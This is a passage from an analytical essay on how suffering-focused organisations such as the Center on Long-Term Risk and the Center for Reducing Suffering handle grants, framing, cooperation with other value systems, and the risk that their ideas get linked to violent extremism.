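The center still states on the same *About us* page that its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, that suffering, especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", and that it works within "commonsensical value pluralism". But its ethics have become easier to miss on its website. In April 2026 the menu linked to an essay called "The case for suffering-focused ethics". By the end of June a new menu no longer included the link. The center gave no reason for the change, and removing the link does not mean it has withdrawn the essay.

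Its grants have moved in the same direction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants, including $26,000 in 2018 for surveys on ethical views and wild animal suffering, $39,200 in 2019 for research on wild animal welfare, and $47,409 in 2020 to the charity Animal Ethics for bringing wild animal suffering into academia and animal advocacy. In December 2024 the fund paid for the last year of Ali Ladak's doctorate on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds. It has since made three grants, totalling about $8,000, none of them for ethics or advocacy. Three grants are too few to show much about what the managers would reject.

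The managers explained why they were wary in 2020. They tentatively thought that careful work on wild animal suffering could change people's moral outlook for a long time, but they feared accidental harm from uncooperative activists, such as blanket advocacy for destroying rainforests. They judged that Animal Ethics was framing the subject well, and decided to examine this kind of work more closely before funding more of it.

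The case for research also depends on whom the Center on Long-Term Risk needs to reach. Its *2025 Plans* say that many promising technical measures against s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. Few people there share the center's ethics, but they can still use its findings. The center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, followed up the work on emergent misalignment, and that its 2025 summer fellowship drew a record number of applications. This is the best evidence that any of the precautions has achieved something. It shows that a suffering-focused group can do work that large companies take up, but not that the group had to give up advocacy first.

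Publishing only technical work may make it harder to recruit committed people. In 2020, the fund's managers noticed that several of the most active people working on s-risks had built an activist identity around wild animal suffering. If moral concern about animals brought them to the subject, technical work alone may attract capable researchers who care less about suffering and leave when a better job comes along.

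Research can also backfire. The center studies when its own proposals might make things worse, and has looked at how promoting safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. Outsiders can't judge much of this work because it is not public.

### Open advocacy with limits

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* page lists developing suffering-focused ethics as one of its two lines of research, and the center has been trying to reach more people. In a funding appeal, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) said that four people had joined its team of three, that it was starting a newsletter, and that its yearly budget would rise from roughly $125,000 to at least $200,000. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) adds plans for a fellowship, regular meet-ups and videos. Individual donors provide all its money, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk also has institutional funders, including Coefficient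 Giving. This leaves the Center for Reducing Suffering freer to say what it thinks, although it is now exploring external funding too.

Its precautions concern what it recommends and how it expects people to behave. Baumann's (2021) overview of ways to reduce s-risks leaves out anything likely to cause great controversy or backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether.

Its writers also distance themselves from antinatalism. In the title of an essay reprinted in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding calls the supposed link between antinatalism and reducing suffering "a case of suspicious convergence", meaning a claim that the best way to pursue one goal happens to be the best way to pursue another. He distinguishes reducing suffering for all sentient beings from persuading humans not to have children, and doubts that the second is the best way to achieve the first.

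There are good reasons for the doubt. Humans are a tiny share of sentient beings, so human births are an indirect way to affect the total. The people most likely to listen to an antinatalist message are those who care most about suffering, and children often pick up their parents' values, so a successful campaign could leave the next generation with fewer people who care. It would also attract the hostility that antinatalists already face. However, organisations that keep their distance lose the large audience that antinatalists have gathered online.

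Another of Vinding's essays argues that suffering-focused ethics gives people strong reasons to care about living rich and happy lives, particularly if they want to help others effectively. Ajantaival's *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* (2021) makes a similar case for valuing enjoyable and enriching experiences even on a purely suffering-focused view. These arguments answer the suspicion that such views demand a joyless life, but not fully the complaint that they undervalue joy. A parent may not be reassured to hear that her daughter's happiness matters because it helps prevent suffering.

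Vinding's recent work on virtue changes something more fundamental, the reasons for acting. *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* considers the possibility that nobody can tell which actions make the far future better or worse. Someone who judges acts only by their total consequences would then have no guidance. Vinding imagines a general who could immediately stop his soldiers from torturing people on a large scale. A compassionate person would do so without first working out the effects on the next million years. Virtue can also favour effectiveness. Saving 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive seems more compassionate than saving 10, whatever the ultimate consequences.

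Vinding describes virtue partly as a moral safety net for cases in which other views give no guidance. This is a weak safeguard against violence, because a naive unilateralist who has calculated that an attack would reduce suffering believes his theory does give guidance, so he wouldn't turn to virtue. Vinding also suggests that people might care about having a good character for its own sake. This is a stronger safeguard, because it would restrain the attacker whatever he had calculated. Writers who want to discourage violence should therefore present virtue as part of morality from the start.

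That is closer to Knutsson's position. In a 2023 essay, Knutsson summed up the basics of his moral view as reducing severe suffering and behaving well, and argued that people don't need a grand theory to do either. He described three ways in which such theories can harm the people who hold them:

- They accept a monstrous implication because "all moral theories have counterintuitive implications", as if they had to choose one of the existing theories.
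- They come to see the immoral act as desirable, and behave accordingly.
- They waver on plain moral questions because the overall consequences are hard to assess.

One reader objected online that the view includes an implausible claim, Knutsson's denial that any experience is positive. Another replied that Knutsson does want to make individuals happier, and denies only that pleasure is better than a completely undisturbed state. Both comments are fair. Requiring good behaviour addresses the fear that a speaker might condone killing, but the claim about pleasure still seems strange to most people, and people campaigning to prevent severe suffering don't need to raise it.

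### Being nice to people with other values

The best-known argument for cooperation by a suffering-focused writer is Brian Tomasik's essay *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*. He recommends helping groups with different values when this requires little sacrifice, unless they prove uncooperative, even if one doesn't care about their values in themselves. This is partly because people usually deal with each other more than once.

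Suppose a suffering-focused group and a group that works to prevent human extinction can do each other favours, such as commenting on drafts or mentioning the other's concerns in a popular book. With each favour, the giver loses 1 unit and the receiver gains 3. If they deal only once, a group that receives a favour gains 2 if it returns it and 3 if it doesn't. Now suppose each exchange is followed by another with probability w, and each group stops helping a partner that fails to return a favour. Failing to return one still brings 3, but only once, while steady cooperation brings 2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w) on average. Cooperation is therefore better whenever w is above one third, and at w = 0.9 it brings 20 units.

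People who worry about the long-term future attend the same workshops and apply to the same funders, so w is high among them, and a group that cheats one partner will soon have a bad reputation with the rest. The result depends on both sides having something to offer. If the small group's favours are worth only 0.8 to the large one, the large group loses 0.2 in every exchange, and the losses add up with repetition. A small movement then has to rely on the other side's goodwill. This is another reason for the turn to research, because useful work on AI gives a suffering-focused group something others want.

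The Center for Reducing Suffering gives another reason to avoid conflict, specific to its work on preventing the worst futures. Escalating conflicts are a plausible cause of such futures, so a movement that picks fights might increase the risk it wants to reduce. A movement to prevent them also has potential allies, since nearly everyone agrees that they are worth avoiding.

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) uses a lottery to show how far the agreement goes. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, some of which may lead to futures full of suffering, while reducing s-risks improves the tickets humanity already holds. In an invented example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and 5% of the futures in which it survives contain astronomical suffering, so the overall risk is 4%. Raising the chance of survival to 90% would increase the risk to 4.5%.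 Reducing the share of terrible futures to 4% instead would lower it to 3.2%.

Someone who expects most futures to be good will welcome both changes, while a strong negative utilitarian will welcome only the second, at least if the survivors' suffering is all that matters in the comparison. Cooperating can therefore mean helping partners with work that one expects to increase suffering, or at least not obstructing it. Ajantaival acknowledges these trade-offs and warns against overstating the agreement. He recommends working on dangers that many people want to reduce, such as fanaticism, cruelty among the powerful, and incentives to ignore harm.

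A group can be nice in Tomasik's sense and still speak openly, and he has written bluntly about suffering for years. It can explain exactly where it disagrees with its partners and still comment on their drafts.

### Choosing the words and the cause

Ajantaival lists "narrow associations to particular ethical views" among the obstacles to work on s-risks. Advocates usually respond by discussing the goal without the theory that leads people to it. DiGiovanni presents preventing intense suffering as the top priority of several moral views and a high priority of many others. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Many Roads Lead to Prioritizing Suffering Reduction* starts from the Golden Rule, which most readers already accept.

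David Veldran, a colleague of Vinding's, goes further in *Building the Fortress* (2025). He thinks people are biased towards adding things and suspicious of removing them, so a project devoted to removing suffering sounds barren to them. He proposes that its supporters describe themselves as building a fortress that shelters all sentient beings, with hospitals, peace treaties and just governments as its stones. He writes that this "does not alter its core; it merely reshapes its image".

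OPIS relies on choosing causes that people who otherwise disagree can support. Doctors, patients and politicians can agree, for example, that a man dying of cancer should have morphine. Its founder, Jonathan Leighton, calls his ethical theory xNU+. *Pragmatically reframing ethics* explains that "NU" stands for negative utilitarianism, "x" for a special concern with extreme suffering, and the plus sign for respecting people's wish to thrive and have happy, meaningful lives, which works as a safeguard against causing harm.

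Working on popular causes may leave the largest problems unaddressed. Better access to morphine does nothing directly for wild animals or digital minds, which suffering-focused writers expect to account for most suffering. It may prepare people to care about these later, but donors who have helped cancer patients could equally feel that they have done their share.

Nobody yet knows how much the wording helps. The experiments on trust didn't compare "negative utilitarianism" with "preventing intense suffering", and none of the reports the two centers issued in 2025 and 2026 measures what audiences think after hearing either description.

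### Does softer framing mislead people?

Whether a speaker needs to disclose part of her philosophy depends on whether knowing it would change the listener's decision. A donor who gives money for morphine gets what he paid for, whatever the charity's founder thinks about happiness, but someone about to devote a career to s-risks or adopt suffering-focused ethics has a much stronger claim to hear the unwelcome parts. By this standard, the Center on Long-Term Risk is right to keep a statement of its ethics where applicants can find it, though it would do better to make the statement more prominent.

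The fortress image is more doubtful. It suits people who want those inside the walls to flourish, and Veldran sincerely describes civilisation as often one of our greatest defences against suffering. But a strong negative utilitarian would have no objection in principle to an empty fortress. If she used the image, listeners would picture a safe home for the living, and they could fairly feel deceived when they learned that an empty one would also satisfy her. A critic could then easily quote Veldran's remark that the new image leaves the core unchanged.

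The plus sign in xNU+ raises a similar question. The paper openly says that the framework has to respect people's intuitions about life to be "viable and acceptable", even if that means more extreme suffering. It also follows Thomas Metzinger in calling the urge to prolong our own existence a bias. A suspicious reader could conclude that the safeguard against harm is a concession to public opinion and might disappear if opinion changed. The paper holds that such constraints apply less strongly to animals, and its aims include preventing the existence of future beings who would suffer intensely. Readers who know only the campaign for morphine would probably be surprised by this. Limits that a writer believes in, like Knutsson's, are easier to defend than limits adopted to make a theory acceptable.

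### Does silence leave the subject to extremists?

Some people will conclude that life contains too much suffering whether or not any charity says so, because they are ill or have watched slaughterhouse footage. If careful writers avoid the subject, these people will mostly find efilists when they look for others who agree.

When organisations say little about their ethics, journalists also have nobody to quote, as the coverage of the Palm Springs bombing showed. Some defenders of negative utilitarianism reject killing, but a reporter on deadline is unlikely to think of an organisation that mentions its ethics in two sentences on a web page.

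Open advocacy has the opposite risk of creating more pessimists, some of whom go on to join forums that excuse violence. Suppose 1,000 people a year come to think that suffering outweighs happiness, and 10% of them, or 100 people, end up in such forums. If moderate writers offered an alternative, the share might fall to 6%, but their writing would also persuade more people that suffering outweighs happiness. The number who reach those forums would still fall if the writing persuaded fewer than about 670 additional people, but would rise to 120 if it persuaded 1,000. These figures are invented, and the two that matter most, how many people moderates divert and how many they newly persuade, are unknown. A writer who addresses people already drawn to efilism should do better on both counts than one who addresses the general public.

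Suffering-focused writers can address nonexistence directly. In one of the pieces in his collection, Vinding argues that it isn't tragic if new sentient beings never come into existence, and an efilist would agree. But he adds that death is bad because it involves suffering, thwarted preferences and unfinished projects, which someone who never existed doesn't have. This gives readers who come with the efilist's question a reason not to want anybody dead.

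The two centers have in effect divided the work. The Center on Long-Term Risk does research that people of any ethical view can use, and the Center for Reducing Suffering argues for suffering-focused ethics in public. This is sensible, but they are less separate than they look. Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering and also helps to manage the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant fund, so a critic could easily connect them. The public advocacy also depends on the Center for Reducing Suffering's small budget, which totals about $200,000 a year.
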